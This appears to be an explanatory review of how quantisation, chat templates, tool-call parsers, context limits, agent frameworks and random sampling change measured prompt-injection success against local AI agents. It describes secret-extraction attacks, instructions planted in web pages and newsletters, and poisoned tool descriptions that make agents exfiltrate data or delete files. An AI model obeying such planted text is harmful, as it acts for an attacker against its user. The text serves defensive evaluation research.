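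These differences aren't enough to rank the formats. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusals fell by 22.7 points after AWQ. Kaya also applied AWQ to that model and found that its compliance with jailbreaks barely changed (+1.0 points). The two studies used different prompts and probably different AWQ settings, either of which could explain the gap. Kaya excluded the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 3B from the analysis because it was broken.

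### The same secret in two packages

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on quantisation and attacks. They put a secret key in a model's system prompt and told the model to keep it confidential. They then tried to extract the key with sixteen kinds of attack, making about 1,000 attempts per setting, and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the reply. The experiment tests whether a model follows its instructions when somebody else's text contradicts them. It doesn't test indirect prompt injection, because the models had no tools and the attacker talked to them directly.

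The quantised copies came from two sources: Ollama's own library, and TheBloke, a prolific publisher of quantised models on the Hugging Face website. These are the attack success rates (ASRs):

| Model and source | Unquantised | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 18.21% | 14.29% | 15.69% | 18.61% | 15.49% | 40.95% | 69.52% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 19.39% | 63.27% | 61.22% | 62.24% | 58.16% | 70.41% | 67.35% |
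| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 6.14% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 6.04% | 4.02% | 8.05% | 1.61% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 11.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 25.51% | 29.59% | 17.35% | 13.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 21.18% | 10.04% | 11.35% | 18.37% | 16.87% | 22.59% | 32.33% |

At 4 bits, CodeLlama leaked its secret in 15.49% of attempts in one package and 58.16% in the other. Without quantisation, the rates from the two sources were close, at 18.21% and 19.39%. Someone who read about one 4-bit copy and tested the other would get a rate either almost four times as high or just over a quarter as high, even though the model's name and bit width were the same.

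TheBloke's figures for CodeLlama probably rest on fewer attempts than the stated 1,000. All seven match a whole number of successes out of 98 (57 out of 98 is 58.16%, for example), which would be very unlikely with 1,000 attempts. Even with 98 attempts, the gap is too large to be chance, but the differences among TheBloke's copies from 4 to 8 bits are well within sampling error.

Evertz and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the gap, but the table makes rounding an unlikely explanation. Rounding errors at 8 bits are about 18 times smaller than at 4, so if rounding had weakened CodeLlama, TheBloke's 8-bit copy should have behaved much like the original, but its ASR was 63.27%. The cause seems more likely to be something else that TheBloke's quantised copies shared, such as the software that ran them or a different chat template.

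The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to explain by rounding alone. Its ASR was 21.18% without quantisation, 10.04% at 8 bits and 32.33% at 2 bits. It would be odd for the mildest compression to halve the ASR while stronger compression raised it. The packages may again have differed in some other way.

Evertz and colleagues observe that models compressed to 2 or 3 bits appear more vulnerable. CodeLlama fits this pattern, as does Llama 3.1 at 2 bits. But Ollama's Llama 2 had its lowest attack success rate, 1.61%, at 2 bits, possibly because compression had damaged it too much to repeat a key. Asking it to repeat the key, with no instruction to hide it, would have shown whether it could.

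### What publishers leave out

If packages differ this much, it would help to know how each one was built. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded the publisher's full build environment, which includes the compiler and its floating-point settings. Only 19 of the 198 description pages named the llama.cpp release used for quantising.

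Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. From the description pages alone, they couldn't reproduce any Q4_K_M file exactly. For the three Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had stored some parts at higher precision than the standard recipe specifies, so 75 to 100 blocks of weights differed from the standard version. The publisher's page still listed them only as "Q4_K_M". Once Liu and Tsai used the real recipe and the right compiler setting, they rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit, including some 8-bit ones.

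The sample text used for calibration is another hidden choice. Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's calibration data from the same text and got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

Some of these differences may not matter for security. Two files built with different compiler settings predicted text almost equally well, and the 0.06% difference could have been chance. Nobody has measured whether such files differ in how easily an attacker can hijack them. If the original file is still available, the missing details don't prevent an exact repetition, because a second team can download the file instead of quantising the model again. The missing details become a problem when a paper gives only a model's name and "4-bit", or when the publisher has replaced the file.

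Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found that 53 lacked the details needed to identify the exact model, such as its version or quantisation level. None of the 53 discussed the problem.

### More compliant, less compliant or incoherent

Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether compression weakens a model's safeguards. They ran Qwen3 4B on four tests of 300 prompts each, at full precision and in three compressed formats, and had another language model judge the replies. The largest changes came with INT4. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, shows how large a change between two samples of 300 must be to exceed sampling error at the 95% level.

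| Test | Full precision | INT4 | Change (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive requests carried out | 42.7% | 53.7% | +11.0 | 7.9 |
| Everyday requests handled well | 66.0% | 57.7% | −8.3 | 7.7 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 19.0% | +4.3 | 6.0 |
| Explicit instructions followed | 83.3% | 82.3% | −1.0 | 6.0 |

Only the first two changes exceed sampling error, and the second barely does. None of the changes under AWQ or 8-bit compression exceed it. The paper makes twelve such comparisons, so one borderline result could easily be due to chance. The rise in deceptive compliance is more convincing, although it would narrowly fail the strictest correction for twelve comparisons. All the copies answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be a more sensitive test. The claim that INT4 makes this model more likely to fulfil unsafe requests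 needs more data.

The smaller Qwen3 1.7B degraded much more. On 450 unsafe requests, the share of incoherent replies, which kept repeating the same phrases, rose from 3% at full precision to 42% at INT4. On the same requests, the share that the judge counted as fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. The two INT4 figures add up to more than 100%, so if they cover the same replies, the judge must have counted at least 88 repetitive replies as fulfilled requests. Some of those may still have contained harmful content, but part of the apparent loss of safety probably occurs because the model is broken and no longer refuses clearly.

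The same damage would probably lower an agent's ASR, because an agent that repeats itself seldom produces a valid tool call. Compression would therefore make the model look more dangerous in the chat test and safer in the agent test.

Agnihotri and colleagues also found that some inputs make the compressed copy comply more often without having that effect on the original.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines how scoring errors can be mistaken for effects of compression. A scorer can hide a real change even if it makes the same errors at every precision, but it can create a false one only if its errors vary with precision, for instance because compression makes a model phrase its refusals in a way the scorer misses. The team's first keyword scorer found only a third of the refusals in a hand-labelled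 sample, partly because one family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe and the keywords had a straight one. The team deliberately included many such cases in the sample, so the scorer did better on typical replies.

With the corrected scorer, the average refusal rate for harmful requests across eight models with under 2 billion parameters fell by 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits. Calibrating against human labels reduced this drop to 3.6 points, and the rise in replies that complied was 2.6 points. The calibrated figures assume that replies the automatic scorers put in the same category were equally harmful at every precision, and there were too few human labels to check this. The average effect still looks small, but the change in non-refusals varied widely between models, from −1.2 to +18.5 points.

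Fang, Ding and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about compression in *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025). They altered the instructions in programming exercises and measured how much performance 12 models lost, before and after quantisation. The quantised copy lost less in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%). They conclude that quantised models are often more robust, but this split would be unremarkable if quantisation made no difference. The alterations they call attacks were random capital letters, synonyms, and translation into German and back. None of these gives the model a competing instruction, so the study has little bearing on whether a compressed agent is easier to hijack.

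Kaya's experiment does the most to explain why studies disagree. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% in a standard 4-bit copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B changed in the other direction. When given the start of a compliant reply, its 4-bit copy produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original.

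To test whether any disturbance of the weights would do this, Kaya made more copies with errors of the same size in random patterns. The rates of these copies moved in both directions, and the changes averaged close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real rounding error, the estimated effect reversed too, although neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original. The effect therefore seems to depend on the pattern of errors, which differs between quantisation methods. Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's rate, even though it uses as many bits per weight as another 4-bit format that did change the rate of Qwen2.5 3B.

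This evidence comes from three small models and relies mostly on an automatic judge. It suggests that there is no general answer to whether quantisation makes models easier to attack, and that people have to test the file they intend to use.

### Agents with tools

All of these tests concern chat, secret-keeping or code. A few studies cover quantised agents, but none includes attacks. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for the skills an agent needs, such as calling tools and planning a series of steps. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, 4-bit compression had no clear effect on Qwen3.5 agents of three sizes. The 9-billion-parameter model completed 80.0% of tasks at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits.

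Compression can damage an agent in ways that would matter in an attack but don't show in its task score. Jang and colleagues ran agents on simulated customer-service tasks with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights, and compression didn't significantly change any model's score. But on telecom tasks, the share of Gemma 4 31B's calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3% at 4 bits. Its score barely changed, from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted only tasks completed with at most two failed calls, 4-bit compression lowered the score by 16.7 points.

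If a harness for testing attacks lets the agent retry after an invalid call, compression may leave the ASR unchanged, but if it stops at the first invalid call, the compressed agent will look harder to hijack. Compression doesn't always cause this kind of damage. Among the models Jang and colleagues tested on telecom tasks, the only small local one, Qwen3.5 9B, made hardly any such errors at either precision.

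Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, made a tool fail temporarily and checked whether agents running on small local models tried again and finished their tasks. On the ten tasks that both copies of Qwen2.5 7B could do without the fault, the 8-bit copy's recovery rate was 35 percentage points higher than the 4-bit copy's with one system prompt and 50 points lower with another. The result also depended on scoring. With one prompt, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B led the 4-bit copy by 28.3 points over all 20 tasks, but it often submitted an expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" where the instructions asked for a single number, and the harness accepted this. When Hu rescored the same logs and rejected such answers, the 8-bit copy trailed by 15.0 points.

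Attack studies that mention quantisation rarely isolate its effect. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that injected text succeeded 47.0% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B and 42.5% against Qwen2.5 14B, but only the 14B model ran at 4 bits. The drop could come from the size, the compression or both. Brzezowska's student poster *Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks Against Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes preliminary runs that vary the precision. Llama 3.2 was somewhat less vulnerable at 4 bits, a difference of 9%, while 8-bit and 16-bit copies behaved almost identically. These runs used direct attacks on models without tools.

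No published experiment seems to have planted instructions for a tool-using agent and varied only the precision of its weights. The hijacked pump in the blog post on home-made agents shows that a 4-bit model can fall for such an attack, but the blogger didn't run the same model uncompressed.

Without such an experiment, it is hard to guess whether compression would raise or lower an agent's ASR. Compression could make the agent more likely to follow planted instructions but less able to produce valid calls.

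Anyone with enough memory can run this comparison on their own agent by giving both copies the same attacks and counting the attacks whose outcome changes. The count has to be fairly large to be informative. If 10 of 100 attacks change outcome, and 7 of those 10 succeed only on the compressed copy, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time. If the original doesn't fit in memory, an 8-bit copy is a reasonable substitute, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies differed significantly from the original after correction for multiple tests. The 8-bit copy should come from the same publisher and run in the same software as the 4-bit copy, or the comparison may measure differences in packaging rather than compression.

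## Chat templates, tool-call formats and context length

Two people can run the same model file at the same precision and still give the model different input. The software around the model determines how a conversation becomes tokens (the chat template), how the model's reply becomes an action (the parser), how much of a long document fits in the prompt (the context limit) and how the agent renders a web page. Differences in any of these often produce no error message, and such a difference may be why two packages of quantised CodeLlama leaked their secret at such different rates.

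### One question about the weather

Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide from the company whose website hosts many open-weight models, works through a harmless exchange. A user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the developer has supplied a function that takes a place and a unit and returns a number. The program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. The model can't read a list like this, so the chat template turns it into one long string:

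1. The template writes out the developer's instructions, the description of the function and the user's question, with markers where each turn begins and ends. It finishes with the marker that opens the model's own turn.
2. The model continues the text from there. It writes a pair of tags, and between them the function's name and two arguments, "Paris, France" and "celsius".
3. Software finds the tags, reads the name and arguments, and runs the function, which returns 22.
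4. The program adds the call and the result to its list, and the template writes out the whole conversation again.
5. The model continues once more and writes that it is 22°C in Paris.

The model produces only text, and the description of a function is also text. Hugging Face's software builds this description from the function's name, its arguments and the developer's comments. It ignores the code inside the function, so a poisoned description can reach the model even if the code is harmless.

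Model families write this exchange differently. The table compares the template in Qwen's *Key Concepts* with one of the formats in Meta's *Llama 3.1*:

| Part of the exchange | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the function | in the system turn, between tags | in the user's turn in Meta's example, though the system turn also works |
| The call | name and "arguments", between tags | name and "parameters", without tags |
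| The result, 22 | in a user turn, between tags for a tool response | in a turn of its own, with a role reserved for tool output |

Qwen3 therefore receives the number 22 as a special kind of user message, and it would receive Marta's newsletter, including the prank, the same way. Ye and colleagues found that agents were much easier to hijack when they confused tool output with the user's words, so Qwen's format looks like the riskier of the two. A fair test would need one model trained in two versions, one for each format. Comparing attack success rates for Qwen and Llama models wouldn't be enough, because the models also differ in training.

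Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) found in *ChatInject* that attacks imitating a model's markup succeed more often when they match its chat template more closely.

### A wrong or missing template

A chat model learns a particular format in training and works best with it. Two models tuned from the same base model can still use different formats, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* explains that some models expect a tool to be described as a structured list of a function's arguments, while others expect the first lines of a Python function.

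Programs that run models locally handle tool-call formats differently. According to *Tool Calling*, from the documentation of the model-serving program vLLM, users have to choose a template from vLLM's collection to use tools with Llama 3.1 8B. The program llama.cpp has built-in support for the tool formats of several families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo. If it doesn't recognise a model's template, it switches to a generic tool format and records "Chat format: Generic" in its log. The agent still runs, but the model may have to write its calls in a format it never saw in training. Somebody who doesn't read the log could easily mistake the resulting failures for resistance to an attack.

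In the forum post *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a vLLM user reports that the template in vLLM's official guide made Gemma 4 skip its reasoning during tool calls, and that the problem went away without the template. This is one user's experience with one software version, but such a fault could greatly change an attack result. In *MCPTox*, switching reasoning on more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR) against every Qwen3 model.

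Some small models can fail even with the right template. Meta warns that Llama 3.1 8B can't reliably keep up a conversation while its prompt contains tool definitions, and recommends the 70B or 405B model for applications that need both. AgentDojo tasks need both, because the agent has to call tools and then answer the user. Many attack studies use Llama 3.1 8B, and its low benign utility on AgentDojo may partly come from using it in a way Meta advises against.

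### A parser that can't read the call

A tool call starts as text in the model's reply. A parser has to find that text and turn it into a function name and arguments. On the Red Hat inference server, which runs vLLM, the user names the parser in the command that starts the server.

If the model writes a sensible tool call in a format the parser doesn't support, no tool runs, and the harness records a failed attack because it received only text. In the chain of steps from placement to effect, the attack failed at producing a valid call, but the model may have followed the planted instruction completely.

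Xu and colleagues found a fault like this in the original code of DRIFT, one of the defences they tested. DRIFT's parser deleted the first and last characters of the text containing the tool call, which were meant to be brackets, but small models often left the brackets out. A call such as create_event(title="Buy a cactus") would lose its first letter and its closing parenthesis, so the agent would execute nothing. The undefended agent didn't use this parser, so it wasn't affected. They changed the parser to delete brackets only when they were present. Without this fix, they could have credited DRIFT with stopping attacks when its parser had stopped all tool use.

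A parser can't help if the model is unable to produce the required format. CaMeL, another defence in the same study, has the model write a short program instead of individual tool calls. Granite 4.2 8B returned no code in 68% of runs, which left no program to run. Its benign utility was 75.3% with ordinary tool calls and 9.3% under CaMeL. CaMeL also restricts what an agent may do, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

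This casts some doubt on Shaw's finding that qwen2.5-coder:7b couldn't produce a valid tool call. llama.cpp's list of supported native formats has separate entries for Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 2.5, and software without a Coder entry might fail to read that model's calls. Shaw's conclusion that the model's security is unmeasurable would still hold for the setup Shaw used, but its security might be measurable in another.

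The model's unparsed replies usually show why a tool call failed. If they contain the right function name and arguments in an unexpected format, the parser needs fixing. If they contain no recognisable call, the cause is the model or the template.

The record of earlier calls can also cause errors. OpenAI's interface stores a call's arguments as a string of text, while Hugging Face's software expects a structured object and may produce errors or strange behaviour if it gets a string. Qwen also expects an object. Someone who connects a harness written for OpenAI's models to a local model could run into this problem on the agent's second step, after the first call has worked.

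### A context limit that cuts off the payload or the task

Every local program sets a limit on how many tokens the model can handle at once, because a longer context needs more memory. Many users never change the default. Ollama's *Context length* and Docker's *Configuration options* give these values:

| Software | Default context length (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Ollama, less than 24 GiB of graphics memory | 4k |
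| Ollama, 24 to 48 GiB | 32k |
| Ollama, 48 GiB or more | 256k |
| Docker Model Runner with llama.cpp | 4,096 |
| Docker Model Runner with vLLM | the maximum from the model's training |

Ollama advises a context length of at least 64,000 tokens for agents, but its default on a typical home computer is about 4,000. The default depends on the graphics card's memory, so the same model file run with the same command gets about 4,000 tokens on a 16 GiB card and about 32,000 on a 24 GiB card. An attack in a long document may therefore reach the model on one machine but not on the other.

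The documentation isn't entirely consistent. Ollama's FAQ gives a default context length of 4,096 tokens for all users, while Docker says its actual default varies by model. Defaults also change between versions. In *ollama*, a code change for a program that connects to Ollama, the developer tidely recorded that Ollama 0.6.7 had doubled the default from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Checking the running program is safer than trusting the documentation, and the command "ollama ps" lists the context length of each loaded model.

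Suppose Marta's agent has a limit of 4,096 tokens. Its standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 900 tokens, her question 20, the list of subject lines 280 and the choir's newsletter 3,500. That makes 4,700 tokens, 604 too many, and the model's reply has to fit within the limit as well. What happens next depends on what the software does with the excess:

- If it cuts off the end of the newsletter, the prank disappears and the attack fails before the model can read it.
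- If it drops the oldest tokens, two thirds of the instructions and tool descriptions disappear. The model reads the prank but may have no description of the calendar tool, so it can't easily add the cactus.
- If it keeps the instructions and drops the oldest messages, Marta's question disappears. The prankster's line may then be the only request left in the prompt, which could make the attack more likely to succeed.
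- If it returns an error, the run has no outcome, and the harness needs a rule for counting it.

Only the third case could raise the attack success rate (ASR). The others can lower it without any change in how the model responds to planted text. A benign task with a short document may work normally in every case, so good benign utility doesn't rule the problem out unless the benign tasks use documents about as long as those in the attack tasks.

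Some agents shorten documents on purpose. Xu and colleagues' defence, CapLite, cuts each tool result to 6,000 characters, or 1,500 to 2,000 tokens by Qwen's rule of thumb of three to four characters of English per token. A payload past that point never reaches the model. CapLite also checks every action in code, so its protection doesn't depend on this cut. But a harness that shortened documents in the same way without such checks could look secure merely because attackers had put their text past the cut.

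### The same page in four versions

An agent that reads the web also needs a way to turn a page into text. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how much the choice of method matters, using instructions that people had planted on websites. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Many were protests or tricks aimed at automated visitors, such as a demand for random numbers instead of a summary.

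The researchers took 100 different instructions with the pages that contained them, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four versions. *Plain text* is the page without its markup. *HTML* is the page's source code, including comments and scripts. The *raw response* also contains the technical headers that a server sends with a page. The *snapshot* comes from a browser and preserves information about what is visible and clickable. This gave 5,200 runs, and they read every reply.

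| Version of the page | Planted instruction followed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Planted instructions worked more than three times as often in plain text as in HTML. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because most people hide such instructions, for instance in white text on a white background. The HTML includes the styling that hides the text, which may warn the model, while in plain text the instructions look like part of the article.

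They attribute the errors to pages that were too long for some models' context windows, especially those of small models. A run that ends this way is not evidence of resistance. But the errors don't explain most of the gap between HTML and plain text. Even if the failed HTML runs had been as vulnerable as the plain-text runs, the HTML rate would have risen only from 1.1% to about 1.9%. The markup itself probably makes a difference, at least on average across these models.

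The plain-text rate may also be too low. About half of the instructions the researchers collected were in server headers, which appear only in the raw response. If the 100 sampled instructions included many of these, the plain-text versions of those pages contained no attack, and the models followed a larger share of the instructions they received.

Small models followed 8.0% of the planted instructions in plain text, more than any other group. These instructions mostly asked for a change in what the model wrote, which even a weak model can do, so the small models' limited ability did little to protect them. The models had no tools, so the study measures whether a model follows planted text, not whether an agent completes a harmful action. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it anyway.

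Someone repeating an attack on a web-browsing agent might switch from HTML to plain text because a small model can't handle the longer input, but the switch also changes the attack.

### Message boundaries and wording

Few controlled experiments have measured how the prompt's format affects attacks on tool-using agents. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) comes fairly close. Han gave agents a malicious tool that claimed to report a computer's status, and in some runs a false memory that the user had already approved it. Han then added a label telling the agent to inspect the tool's code before using it, and not to use it if the code wasn't available. The agents failed to refuse the malicious tool in 90.6% of runs with neither the label nor the memory, and in 9.4% with the label alone. In this experiment, the label's wording mattered much more than its layout. A meaningless label of the same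 length and format had almost no effect, while the real label lowered the failure rate whether it was in the system prompt, the tool's description or the user's message.

The boundaries between messages seem to matter more. Han cites a study of almost 1.9 million responses in which models received two conflicting instructions. Models followed the first instruction in 72.4% to 94.7% of cases when both were in the same message, but in 22.9% to 62.7% when they were in separate messages. The effect of position also reversed between model families. A template that merges two messages into one could therefore change which instruction a model follows, although the study didn't test hijacked agents.

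### How much the agent framework matters

Most developers build agents with a framework, a ready-made library that connects the model to its tools. The framework sets many of these choices, including the prompt's layout, the parser and the handling of errors. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in 12 setups. Eleven setups each used a different framework, and the twelfth used OpenAI's interface without one. Each agent had access to five harmless tools, a folder containing a fake secret and a second server with poisoned tool descriptions. The 45 attack scenarios were designed to make the agent send data to an address the researchers controlled.

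The model mattered far more than the framework. Attacks succeeded in 1.5% of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. With all models pooled, nine of the setups, including the one without a framework, had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Han cites another large study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

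The three exceptions have mostly mechanical causes. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the calls that sent data out, even though the models still produced them. Pydantic AI's was 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the poisoned tool shared a name with a harmless one, so the agent never started, and the researchers scored 250 such runs as resistant. Without those runs, the rate would be 25.0%, the same as in most other frameworks. Rejecting duplicate names usefully protects against attacks that reuse a tool's name, but those runs are not evidence of how a model in Pydantic AI responds to a poisoned description.

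The third exception, smolagents, had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code instead of structured definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on structured definitions carries over poorly to this format. This is plausible, but smolagents also checks tool calls less strictly than other frameworks, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

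The pooled rates also hide differences within individual models. For the median model, the highest and lowest rates among the nine similar frameworks were 10.2 percentage points apart. The gap was 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick and zero for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B. Part of this is noise, because each rate rests on at most 45 scenarios and 6.5% of the individual verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the whole experiment. By a rough calculation, that much change would produce a gap of about 8 points among nine identical frameworks. The typical gap is therefore hardly larger than chance would produce, but the gap for Llama 4 Maverick is much larger. Somebody who repeats an attack on that model in a different framework could get a very different result without making any mistake.

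All 18 models ran in the cloud, and none was a small local model. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how often the agents completed their tasks without an attack, so some of the lower attack success rates could reflect inability rather than resistance. The framework would probably matter more for small models, because they more often write tool calls that one framework accepts and another rejects. Even with the much larger Llama 4 Scout, 30 runs in the CrewAI framework ended because the model's tool calls had the wrong format. The researchers counted these runs as errors and left them out of the attack success rate. Counting them as resisted attacks would have made Llama 4 Scout look safer in CrewAI than it was.

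## Variation between runs and between machines

Two people can run the same model file with the same chat template, framework and input and still get different results. Much of this variation is deliberate, since most software picks tokens partly at random. Some of it comes from rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and remains when the user turns off random sampling.

### Temperature, seeds and a single attempt

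Suppose Marta's agent has just read the newsletter with the prank. The model gives a 60% probability to a token that begins its answer about choir practice and 40% to one that begins a calendar call. At temperature 1, the software draws from these probabilities, so the prank works in about 40% of runs if nothing goes wrong later. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which lowers the probability of the calendar call to 31%. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the software always picks the more probable token, so the prank never works, though it would work every time if the probabilities were reversed.

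Temperature therefore changes both the attack success rate (ASR) and how much it varies. It also changes the success rate on ordinary tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a coding agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Fixing the seed makes the generator repeat its draws, which helps to reproduce one particular run. It doesn't help to estimate a rate, because ten runs with the same seed are close to one run copied ten times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the seed for chat models that received harmful requests. Refusals flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single test put 7.6% of the prompts in the wrong category.

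A single attempt gives little information about how often an attack works. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate in about 95% of experiments. One common method gives an interval of 21% to 100% after one success in one attempt, and 0% to 79% after one failure.

### Twenty-five attempts at the same attack

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

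P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. This matters when an attacker can easily try again, for instance by emailing the same agent every day.

CAISI repeated five injection tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and sending a ransom note. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

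The attacked cases must differ widely in how likely an attack is to succeed, because a single probability can't produce both a 57% success rate on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, fewer than one case in a billion would resist all 25, so the second figure would be practically 100%. A chance of about 6% would give 80% after 25 attempts, but only 6% on one. About a fifth of the cases resisted all 25 attempts, and attacks on the rest succeeded often enough to bring the average for a single attempt up to 57%.

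Many different mixtures of success rates would fit. For example, a fifth of the attacks might never work while each of the others works 71% of the time. Alternatively, just over half might always work, about a quarter occasionally, and a fifth never. Counting the attacks that succeed on all 25 attempts would distinguish these two cases, since almost none would do so in the first and more than half would in the second.

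The three measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a consistent agent always falls for the same half of the attacks and never for the rest, while an erratic agent has a 50% chance of falling for any attack on each attempt.

| Agent | Mean ASR | Success in any of 5 attempts | Success in all 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 97% | 3% |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of difference with intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between tasks. It would be 1 for the consistent agent and 0 for the erratic one.

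Researchers who have run each attack m times can estimate the other two measures without further runs. If an attack succeeded c times, the chance that k runs picked at random from the m include at least one success is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance that all k succeeded is C(c, k)/C(m, k). For an attack that worked in 3 of 10 runs, the estimated chance that two attempts include at least one success is 53%, and the estimated chance that both succeed is 7%.

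Bjarnason and colleagues applied these formulas to coding tasks. In one configuration, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. This agent evidently falls between the two invented ones, with stable outcomes on some tasks and outcomes that change from run to run on others.

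In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent gave nearly the same overall score, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a scale of 100. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 changed between runs. Repeating the whole benchmark would therefore confirm the score, even though a case picked at random has an even chance of being unstable.

### How many attacks a comparison needs

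For small samples and rates near 0% or 100%, researchers often use the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the observed rate in n attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

When there are no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²):

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
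| 1 | 79% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 43 | 8.2% |
| 144 | 2.6% |
| 380 | 1.0% |

The third row is Shaw's corrected result for llama3.1:8b. If the true rate were 5%, all 43 attempts would still fail about one time in nine. The original 62.8% has an interval of 48% to 76%, so chance can't explain the drop. The fourth row comes from *Learning to Inject* (2026), where two of AgentDojo's standard attacks never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 144 pairs of tasks. With 949 pairs, the interval for a different attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 21.0% to 26.4%.

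The formula assumes that every attempt is independent, which makes the interval too narrow for a benchmark like AgentDojo. Its pairs reuse the same few dozen injection tasks, and an agent that can't complete one of them will fail every pair that contains it. The interval also doesn't account for variation in an attack's wording. Rahman and Kim rewrote one attack in five ways and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o. The success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so a precise rate for one version would have been little help in predicting the rate for another.

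Comparing two rates takes more data than estimating one. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Shaw calculated that detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 35% with 80% power requires 62 attack scenarios per condition. With the 43 scenarios Shaw had, the power would be about 65%, so roughly one experiment in three would miss a defence that stops more than a third of successful attacks. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with the same power would require 388 scenarios per condition.

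The number needed also depends on how often attacks succeed without a defence. Against gpt-5.6-terra, 1 of 43 attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with one of the defences switched on. Shaw rightly treats this comparison as too small to show anything, because even a perfect defence could only have reduced the successes from one to none.

### Repeating a whole benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest study of how agents' scores vary between runs. They combined three models with two agent frameworks and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Scores were no more stable at temperature zero, where Qwen3 32B in one framework scored between 19.8% and 25.2%.

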